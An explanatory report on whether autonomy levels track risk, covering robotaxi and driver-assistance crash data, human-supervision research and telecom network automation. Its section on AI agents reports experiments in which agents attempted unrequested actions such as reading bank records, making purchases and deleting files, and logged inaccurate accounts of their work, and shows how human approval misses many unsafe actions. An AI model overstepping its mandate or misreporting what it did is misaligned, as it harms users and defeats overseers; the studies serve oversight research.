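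Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Level 2 fleet and a Level 4 fleet have identical sets of 100 crashes. In each set, five crashes deploy an airbag, 15 leave a vehicle needing a tow, and 80 involve another driver leaving a scratch that costs a few hundred dollars to fix. The Level 4 operator must report 20 crashes, a quarter of them with an airbag deployment. The Level 2 manufacturer must report only five, all with an airbag deployment. Anyone comparing the two files would conclude that Level 2 crashes are four times as likely to be serious.

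Trends over time are unreliable for a similar reason. Until the 2025 amendment narrowed the rule, ADS operators had to report almost any physical contact, so their reported crash counts could have fallen since then even if their cars drove no better.

NHTSA also never learns of many Level 2 crashes. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers may not hear about a crash unless the owner calls. Others receive data from the car almost immediately. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more.

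Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash and whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD). The public record can therefore lack the operating conditions that SAE wants stated alongside the level.

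### Waymo compared with human drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, has made the most useful independent comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They worked as follows:

1. They took 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
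2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, occurred during manual driving, or were not really crashes. They also removed two with no usable description, leaving 736.
3. They read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 of them, or 22%.
4. They picked out the 64 of these that involved a Waymo with no human driver, and divided by the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Waymo had published for the period.
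5. For human drivers, they counted police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years and divided by federal mileage estimates. They excluded freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true difference was probably between 60% and 75%.

The third step, sorting crashes by severity, matters most. Driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes of all kinds in those 50 million miles, or about 7.4 per million. Without the sorting, Waymo would have appeared to crash almost twice as often as human drivers, instead of about a third as often.

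The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about 555,000 miles.

A separate Waymo analysis covers more than five times the distance, 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. By then its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, where their rate of injury crashes was 84% lower than the human rate.

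The company's human benchmark also starts with police-reported crashes off freeways in the same places, but Waymo makes two further adjustments. It raises the human injury rate on the assumption that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. The two analyses agree closely on the percentage but not on the underlying rates:

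| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Which Waymo injury crashes count | Those a reasonable person might have reported to the police | Any with an alleged injury |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% | 82% |

Correcting the human rate of 1.49 for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, would raise it to about 2.2. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from where Waymo drives. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, which also covers Oakland and other surrounding cities. Waymo's benchmark, weighted toward the streets its cars use, is 6.71. The estimated reduction is 76% with the lower benchmark and 90% with the higher one, so Waymo looks safer than human drivers either way.

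Neither result shows that driverless cars are safer than careful drivers. The human crashes include those of drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than this average does not by itself make a fleet "safe". They also had no data on mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. If Waymo drives unusually often on slow streets, some of the difference in injuries is due to where it drives.

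Before the IIHS study appeared, David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was less likely to end in a crash than a comparable trip by a human driver (Fortune, 2026). The newer evidence resolves much of his objection, because both analyses compare driving in the same cities and exclude freeways, and Waymo also adjusts for neighborhoods. But they still compare fleets over millions of miles and do not pair trips by time of day or weather.

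Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles, and it had none. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

The human benchmark also includes people who had driver assistance switched on, so these studies compare Level 4 with a mixture of lower levels. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison that comes somewhat closer to separating those levels. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which often have modern driver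 assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars closed little of the gap. But it is not clear from the claims whether a Level 2 feature was on, and driver assistance packages also include emergency braking, which SAE does not count toward the level.

The IIHS researchers praise Waymo's record but criticize the federal data. They had to remove duplicates by hand and interpret vague or redacted descriptions, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. They want every company to report its mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles kept separate. IIHS president David Harkey says in the group's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

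### Other companies at Level 4

If the level determined the risk, other Level 4 companies would have records like Waymo's. Cruise, which General Motors owned, is a partial test. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people might have reported to the police, 32 of them in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

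Teoh and colleagues calculated no crash rate for Cruise because they had usable mileage only for Waymo, which had 1.56 such crashes per million miles in San Francisco. To match that rate with 32 crashes, Cruise would have needed roughly 20 million driverless miles in the city. Waymo drove only 16 million there by the end of 2024, mostly after Cruise had stopped. Cruise therefore probably crashed more often per mile than Waymo at the same level in the same city.

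Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025, and NHTSA treats these cars as ADS. According to Fortune (2026), they had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. The magazine compared this rate with two figures for human drivers: one minor collision every 229,000 miles, according to Tesla, and one crash every 500,000 miles, according to NHTSA. Tesla's robotaxis therefore crashed about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's figure and more than eight times as often by NHTSA's.

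Those multiples are misleading because Tesla has to report minor contacts that human drivers rarely report. The same method would make Waymo look almost four times as dangerous as human drivers, since its cars had one reported crash of any kind every 134,000 miles.

Comparing the two companies with each other is fairer. Tesla's figures work out to 17.5 reported crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's 7.4. Because Tesla had only 14 crashes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 29, which is still above Waymo's. The reporting rules favored Tesla, because its service began after the 2025 amendment had removed many minor contacts, while all of Waymo's crashes in this comparison were reported under the older, broader rules. Tesla also had safety monitors aboard for most of its miles, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*,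 while Waymo's driverless cars had none.

The cities and years differ, and Tesla's mileage is an estimate, but the gap between Tesla and Waymo is a factor of about 2.3, not much smaller than the factor of 3.2 between human drivers and Waymo.

Tesla's newer Cybercab shows why a crash count alone is not enough to judge risk. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reports eight crashes in the first two months of service but gives no mileage. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the four crashes in driverless service happened at no more than about 8 km/h (5 mph). Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver in the car. The supervised cars therefore had the worse crashes, but speed is a more likely explanation than supervision.

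Regulators also look into problems that have not yet caused a crash. NHTSA opened a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, speed in school zones. The petition is based on three videos, and the agency lists no crashes or injuries. A fleet can therefore break a safety rule without yet affecting its crash rate.

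Rarely running into the car ahead may be one thing that Level 4 companies' vehicles have in common. Jang looked at rear-end crashes serious enough to involve an injury, tow or airbag, and counted how often the driverless vehicle hit the car ahead for each time another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. For driverless vehicles it was 0.12, and without Waymo it was 0.14, although so few crashes remained that the true figure could be as high as 0.45. The ratio doesn't show how often driverless vehicles have other kinds of crash.

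### Level 2: deaths without mileage

The federal data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for any Level 2 feature, because the companies do not report the miles driven with the feature on. Tesla publishes its own crash rates, but Goodall showed that freeway driving accounted for most of Autopilot's apparent advantage in the older figures.

Road type still matters because Tesla owners now use the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature more in cities. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. From January to September 2026, Tesla cars using driver assistance had 414 airbag crashes off highways and 536 on highways, a combined total about 2.7 times as high as a year earlier.

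Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles and that the system is becoming less safe. The shift to city streets would explain little of such an increase. If city miles are about twice as dangerous as freeway miles, as Goodall assumed, raising the city share of miles from 36% to 42% would raise the average crash rate by only about 4%. But the crash counts appear to cover all of Tesla's driver assistance systems, while the mileage shares cover only FSD, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable crash rate for either road type.

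Reports of individual deaths have the same limitation. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further fatal US crashes in which Tesla reported that one of the two features was engaged. They also question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. A feature can be engaged during a crash without causing it, and without knowing the miles driven, nobody can tell whether human drivers would have had more or fewer than three fatal crashes.

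The clearest recent case involves comma.ai, which sells devices that add Level 2 driver assistance to ordinary cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation on September 21, 2026, into about 30,000 devices running openpilot, the company's open-source software. In each of the five crashes, a car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured in four of the five.

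The agency suspects that openpilot did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead. It also quotes advertising in which comma.ai promised hours of driving without intervention but told drivers in the small print to stay alert. In one fatal crash in Louisiana, a Toyota hit a stopped first responder's vehicle. The company reported that the device seemed to be running third-party software. If so, a car's owner can change how a Level 2 system behaves without changing its level.

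These crashes are severe and appear to share a cause, which is good reason to investigate them, but they do not establish a crash rate. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, two fatal crashes would be normal in about 90 million miles of driving, or 3,000 miles for each of the 30,000 devices. The record could be better or worse than the human average, depending on how far owners drove with the devices in use.

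Even this calculation could make comma.ai look safer than it is. The human crash rate comes from city streets, but people tend to use such devices on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. NHTSA also assembled its list from company reports, a consumer complaint and inquiries to police, so the list may be missing some crashes. An investigation like this can identify a dangerous failure long before anyone could calculate whether Level 2 as a whole is more dangerous than Level 4.

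### Level 3: too few cars

Crash records are least useful for assessing Level 3. IIHS calls vehicles with Level 3 systems "very rare", and NHTSA groups them with Levels 4 and 5 as ADS. Anyone studying Level 3 would have to identify each vehicle and its software to separate Level 3 crashes from robotaxi crashes, and would also need mileage data, which companies don't have to report.

A small fleet can't settle the question even if it never crashes. When a fleet has had no crashes, the highest crash rate still compatible with its record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the miles driven. Using the human rates from Teoh and colleagues, a Level 3 fleet would need the following distances to show that it does better than human drivers:

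| Type of crash | Human crashes per million miles | Miles needed without a single crash |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 4.06 | About 740,000 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | About 2 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | About 136 million |

Features such as SAE's example of a traffic-jam system work mainly on freeways, where human drivers crash less often, so the distances needed would be even longer. A manufacturer could therefore gather useful evidence on minor crashes fairly soon, but would need a very large fleet to gather evidence on deaths.

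### An early comparison of automated and human crashes

Before researchers had so many driverless miles to study, they often compared the circumstances of crashes instead of their rates. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding published the best-known study of this kind in *Nature Communications* in 2024. According to Jang's summary, they compared 2,100 accidents of vehicles with ADS or driver assistance to 35,113 accidents of human-driven vehicles, matching them on the conditions in which they happened.

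The automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most of the matched conditions but higher odds in two. Their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning. These are relative odds, not crashes per mile. They also combine driver assistance with ADS, so they can't show whether Level 2 or Level 4 was responsible for the differences.

Later work on driverless vehicles suggests the opposite about turning. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. A language model classified the crash descriptions. A check that did not depend on the model supported the result in most versions, but not when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble robotaxi driving.

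Studies that include mileage give stronger evidence. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles had a 61% lower rate of side-impact and angle crashes than human drivers. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 expected from its benchmark.

Jang does not try to reconcile the two turning results, because the studies asked different questions. The 2024 study also included Level 2 cars, and the newer findings come mostly from Waymo. Both results could be correct if Waymo's cars handle turns better than the average vehicle in the older sample.

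The finding on dawn and dusk is harder to check because Teoh and colleagues counted twilight as daylight. They found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, but robotaxis may drive more at night. Without mileage for each time of day, the higher share doesn't show that darkness is especially dangerous for them.

### How well the levels track risk on the road

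Waymo's Level 4 cars crash much less often than human drivers, who mostly drive at lower levels. This contradicts the claim that higher levels have more incidents per mile, but it could still be true that removing the supervisor from a given system makes that system more dangerous. Outsiders can't test this on Waymo's cars because the company publishes mileage only for the driverless ones.

The records don't show that higher levels have worse crashes either. About 2% of Waymo's injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with about 6% in its human benchmark, but the Waymo figure is based on only about three crashes. Some of the difference comes from robotaxis with nobody inside. A similar calculation isn't possible for Level 2 because of the reporting rules and the crashes missing from the data, so we can't tell from the deaths in the Tesla and comma.ai cases whether Level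 2 crashes are typically worse.

The evidence for a consistent order across settings is stronger, but only within narrow limits. In Waymo's own analysis, its cars have better crash records than human drivers on city streets in all five places covered. Both major analyses exclude freeways, but Waymo has had problems there. It recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

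Driverless cars can also do badly at particular tasks on streets where their average record is good. According to *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026), NHTSA was examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after further reports of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses. If Level 2 cars had fewer problems with school buses but more crashes at intersections, the ranking of the levels by risk would depend on the task.

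The crash records give the least support to the idea that systems at the same level have similar risks. Tesla's supervised robotaxis had more than twice as many reported crashes per mile as driverless Waymos, and Cruise probably crashed more often than Waymo in San Francisco. On this evidence, knowing which company runs a Level 4 car would improve a crash forecast more than knowing that the car is Level 4.

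Roads explain another large part of the pattern. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as many. The effect of supervision is harder to assess. Tesla's robotaxis did worse than Waymo's even with monitors aboard, but the two companies use different technology, so this doesn't show that the monitors were useless.

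The view that levels assign roles fits these results better than the view that more autonomy means more risk. The results also give some support to critics who want a separate measure of risk, since the company and the road both seem more informative about risk than the level. But a new scale would have the same problem as the old one, because until other companies publish their mileage, researchers can calculate reliable crash rates only for Waymo and very few others.

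## Whether human supervision weakens in the middle levels

The crash records don't show whether human supervisors make partly automated cars safer. Psychologists have studied supervision directly, in laboratories and simulators, and some of their findings suggest that risk could peak at the middle levels of autonomy. At low levels, people do most of the work and have to pay attention. At high levels, the system must handle problems without them. In between, a person with little to do has to notice that something has gone wrong and fix it quickly.

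In an example with invented numbers, three cars each face 100 situations per million miles that their software can't handle. The first car's driver does much of the driving and fails to handle one of them. The second car's driver only supervises and fails to handle 10. The third car has no driver, and its backup system fails to handle three. The car in the middle of the scale therefore crashes most. The driverless car is safer than the second only because engineers gave it a backup system. If they had removed the driver from the second car and changed nothing else, it could have crashed 100 times.

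### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Someone who used to run a chemical process by hand may now watch a computer run it for months without anything going wrong. Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The computer may also compensate for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the process is beyond control.

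By the time the operator has to step in, they are out of practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct again. If a reading then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant or their own last adjustment caused it.

The operator also has little sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer must act on minimal information when the plant is likely to need unusual actions.

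The obvious remedies also have problems. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge suggested that operators practice regularly, either by running the system by hand during each shift or by using a simulator. She concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

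Weaker supervision doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system fails 100 times a year and its operator misses 5% of the failures, which causes five accidents. An improved version fails only 10 times a year, but its bored operator misses 40% of the failures, which causes four. The improved system is slightly safer, and would become more dangerous only if the operator missed more than half of the failures. Bainbridge gives no accident rates that would show which effect is usually larger.

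### Experiments on the degree of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments to see how people's performance changes with the "degree of automation". They divided work into four stages: collecting information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within a stage or also took on a later stage. A medical tool that recommended a treatment therefore ranked above one that only diagnosed the patient.

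Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation, with fully manual work at zero, and calculated the correlation between each measure and the ranking. A correlation of 1 means the measure rose consistently with automation, −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means it showed no consistent trend.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with automation |
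|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

People performed better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

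The trade-off was much stronger in experiments comparing systems that only analyze information with systems that choose an action. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 in those experiments, but there were only two of them. In 3GPP's telecom grid, people make all the decisions at Level 2 and start sharing them with the system at Level 3, so supervision might weaken most between those levels.

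The experiments are good evidence that supervisors get worse as automation does more, but they don't show that supervision is worst at the middle levels. Every failure test had a person ready to take over, so the experiments provide no evidence about levels without one. The correlations also show only the direction of each change, not its size. A system could have a correlation of −1 because people took slightly longer to recover from a failure, or because they never recovered.

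### Nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students doing laboratory tasks. Of the other four, only a study of air traffic controllers tested how people coped after a failure, and it found no effect of automation.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with help from a computer system at different degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the 2014 analysis predicted. The expected effects on workload and on handling a failure did not appear.

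Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault was a valve in the plant that failed to close, while the system guiding the crews kept working. If a navigation app keeps working when a tire bursts, the burst tire reveals nothing about how drivers cope without the app. They had four other criticisms:

- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare good times with bad ones.
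- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The awareness test asked crews which plant readings were important, which they could partly answer from general knowledge, and did not ask what the readings were.
- The crews themselves reported feeling less involved when automation was higher, and the study gave those reports little weight.

The objection about the valve is the most serious, but the crews did lose some of the guidance system's help, because the stuck valve also kept the system from moving on to its next step. Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their skepticism about applying the 2014 results to complex workplaces. When they added data from two more test scenarios, they still found no significant effect on response time or task performance.

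The trade-off is therefore fairly well supported for simple tasks but unproven for trained professionals. Training might explain the difference, since nuclear crews practice emergencies in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended. They also work in teams with written procedures.

Some workplaces may not have a middle level. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had told pilots to think of cockpit automation as a series of levels. Several airlines dropped the idea because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't form a single ranking.

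### Drivers at Levels 2 and 3

Car owners get far less training than nuclear crews and have far less time to react. At Level 2, the driver may have to notice a problem without warning. At Level 3, the car should alert the driver to take over, but the driver may have only seconds to respond. At 65 mph, a car travels nearly 500 feet in five seconds. A driver can make sense of a road much faster than an operator can make sense of a chemical plant, but a driver who has been watching a film still has to find the hazard and decide what to do.

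Studies of driver attention at Level 2 have had mixed results, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). Some found that drivers had a poor level of mental workload when partial automation was on, while others found that their workload was similar to that of manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Bainbridge's argument would predict this last result, but neither workload nor glances show how late a driver would act in an emergency.

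Short experiments that measure takeover times directly may make drivers look better prepared than they would be on the road. Someone who gets three takeover requests during an hour in a simulator will soon expect a fourth, while the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go for months without one. The measured times also apply only when the car issues a request. If a Level 3 car fails to detect its own mistake, it will not issue one, and the driver is allowed to be looking elsewhere.

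### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with AI agents, where supervision often means approving or refusing an action before the agent takes it. People catch some bad actions but miss many.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. None of them worked in software. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its task and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

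| Arrangement | Average number of approval requests | Average number of the seven unrequested actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| An AI model allows some actions and passes the rest to the person | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| The person writes rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about four types of action | 10.9 | 4.2 |

Even people who had to decide on every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. They may not have seen some of these as mistakes, since 88% approved a harmless call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%. But about a third also let the agent read private messages and permanently delete an old work timesheet.

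Fewer approval requests did not make people more careful. Participants who wrote their own rules mostly told the agent to ask them, and then approved 67% of the actions it asked about that they had not requested. Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three arrangements. The difference between deciding on every action and writing rules was statistically significant, but the difference between the AI model and the rules was less certain.

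The way an agent presents its request also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. Some of these actions looked harmless unless the reviewer connected them with earlier steps. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Typical time per decision |
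|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Better information cut the share of unsafe approvals by more than half, but decisions took about twice as long and reviewers rejected slightly more safe actions. Most of the gain came from adding facts, and the further gain from organizing them around consequences could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about one in four unsafe actions.

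Reviewing an agent's work afterward is also unreliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant accepted a log entry that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained two. A redesigned display in the last study helped people find errors faster, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

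Software developers have the same difficulty. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked an agent's code by running tests and inspecting the output, but they missed defects that these checks could not reveal. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. These developers were paying attention, so keeping reviewers alert would not be enough to solve the problem.

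Approval can also fail because people turn it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them users had turned approval off. In 31 reports, the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge it.

Supervision still has some value. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight online tasks alone and oversaw an agent doing eight others, all on websites designed to manipulate users. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

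All these rates come from artificial settings. Bad actions made up half of the decisions in one experiment and more than a third in the other, but they would probably be much rarer in ordinary use. If Bainbridge is right about rare events, everyday reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. But people might check more carefully when their own money and files are at stake. A company could add test errors to the actions under review to keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

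### Where risk is likely to peak

These experiments don't support a general rule that risk peaks at the middle levels, because a poor supervisor is usually better than none. In Yan's simulation, risk would have kept rising to the top of the scale. An agent that never asked for permission would have carried out all seven unrequested actions, compared with an average of 2.8 to 4.2 under the three arrangements.

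Risk can fall again at the higher levels only if something does the supervisor's job better than the weakened supervisor did. SAE's driving levels require a replacement, because a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself. Under Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents, a developer can move an agent from Level 4 to Level 5 by removing the approval step and adding nothing in its place. A peak in risk at the middle levels is therefore more plausible for cars than for agents, although crash records can't confirm one without data on the miles driven at Level 2.

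The difference between Hossain and colleagues' displays suggests that poor design makes a peak more likely. But better design can't fully make up for a role that is too demanding. Drivers lose focus over hours of uneventful highway however clear the dashboard is, and a clearer summary won't help a reviewer who runs the wrong test.

Driver monitoring addresses part of the problem. In a Level 2 car, a camera can detect that the driver has looked away and sound a warning before anything goes wrong, so staying attentive no longer depends on the driver's willpower alone. In the invented example at the start of this section, the supervising driver failed to deal with 10 situations. Suppose eight of those failures came from looking away and two from reacting badly while watching the road. If the camera prevented six of the eight, four crashes would remain, which is still one more than the driverless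 car had.

A camera has limits similar to those of the operator's log. It can check where the driver is looking, but a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. It also doesn't stop driving skills from fading through lack of use. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the camera must instead check that the driver is awake and able to respond.

If the driver ignores the warning, a controlled stop would partly make up for the lack of supervision, but switching off the automation would not. The same is true of a missed takeover request at Level 3.

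## Telecom networks: outages and claimed levels

A driverless car can deal with many failures by stopping, but when a phone network stops, its customers lose service and some may be unable to call an ambulance. Outages therefore provide a second test of whether autonomy levels track risk. Ideally, the test would compare how much service customers lose at operators with higher and lower levels. Operators announce their levels and regulators collect outage reports, but outsiders can rarely match the reports to the levels.

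### Who claims which level

*Navigating autonomous networks*, by the IBM Institute for Business Value with TM Forum, reports a 2025 survey of 200 telecom executives in the US, the UK, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia. 6% put their network at Level 4 and none at Level 5. About two-thirds chose Level 1 or 2, and the average was 1.9. When asked about 2028, 22% predicted Level 4 and another 4% predicted Level 5.

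Six percent of the 200 respondents is 12 people, each of whom classified their own organization. The survey also left out China, where operators claim some of the highest levels. According to TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), China Mobile reported an overall level of 3.2 for 2023, and China Telecom reported a little over 3. AIS, a Thai operator, reported Level 3 for handling faults in two parts of its network. TM Forum warns that such self-reported levels don't allow a true comparison between operators.

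In 2024, two dozen operators tried out a common questionnaire on how they handle faults. In the second round, they averaged 2.8 for the radio network and 2.5 for the core, the central part of a network that routes everyone's traffic. TM Forum called these scores relatively low, given that some of the operators had committed to reaching Level 4 by 2025. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, suggested how they might get there on paper. If operators assess themselves without external review, he said in TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, "by 2025 I believe every CSP will reach Level 4". (A CSP is a communications service provider.)

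TM Forum has since certified some Level 4 claims, but for narrow tasks. The Danish operator TDC NET and its supplier Ericsson earned a certificate for saving energy in the radio network, and Telefónica's Brazilian business Vivo reached Level 4 in planning and creating its transmission network. An operator could hold either certificate and still repair faults largely by hand. Some operators don't want Level 4 throughout their networks. Roberto Kung, an Orange executive, told the IBM Institute for Business Value that his company chooses the right level for each part of the network, because forcing Level 4 everywhere makes no sense. TM Forum's *Scaling to AN Level 4 to unlock network value* (June 2026) still described operators as moving gradually from early uses to specific parts of their networks.

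### Efficiency is not the same as safety

The operators' reported benefits combine savings for the company with improvements for customers:

| Operator | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 80% fewer major network faults | How often serious failures happen |
| China Mobile | 3,200 person-years of labor saved | Efficiency |
| AIS | 90% less traffic lost in "extreme scenarios" | Harm, under selected conditions |
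| stc (Saudi Arabia) | Time to narrow down a fault cut from two hours to 15 minutes | Speed of one step in a repair |
| An unnamed Asia-Pacific operator | 20 minutes less to process a fault | Speed of repair |
| TDC NET | About 5% less energy per gigabyte sent | Efficiency |

China Mobile's 80% drop in major faults is the best evidence here that automation reduces harm, but TM Forum doesn't define a major fault or give the number of faults before and after. It also doesn't report how many customers the remaining faults affected, and fewer faults can still cause more lost service if each one is larger.

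Faster diagnosis doesn't always shorten an outage much. If finding a broken part takes 15 minutes instead of two hours, but a technician then needs six hours to reach the site and replace it, the outage shrinks from eight hours to a little over six.

TM Forum's formula for the faults that network changes cause shows how efficiency and harm can move in opposite directions:

Major faults = (1 − share of changes that succeed the first time) × number of changes

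If engineers make 1,000 major changes a year and 99% succeed, 10 cause major faults. If automation then raises the success rate to 99.5% but makes changes so easy that the operator makes 3,000 a year, customers experience 15 major faults a year, even though the risk of each change has halved.

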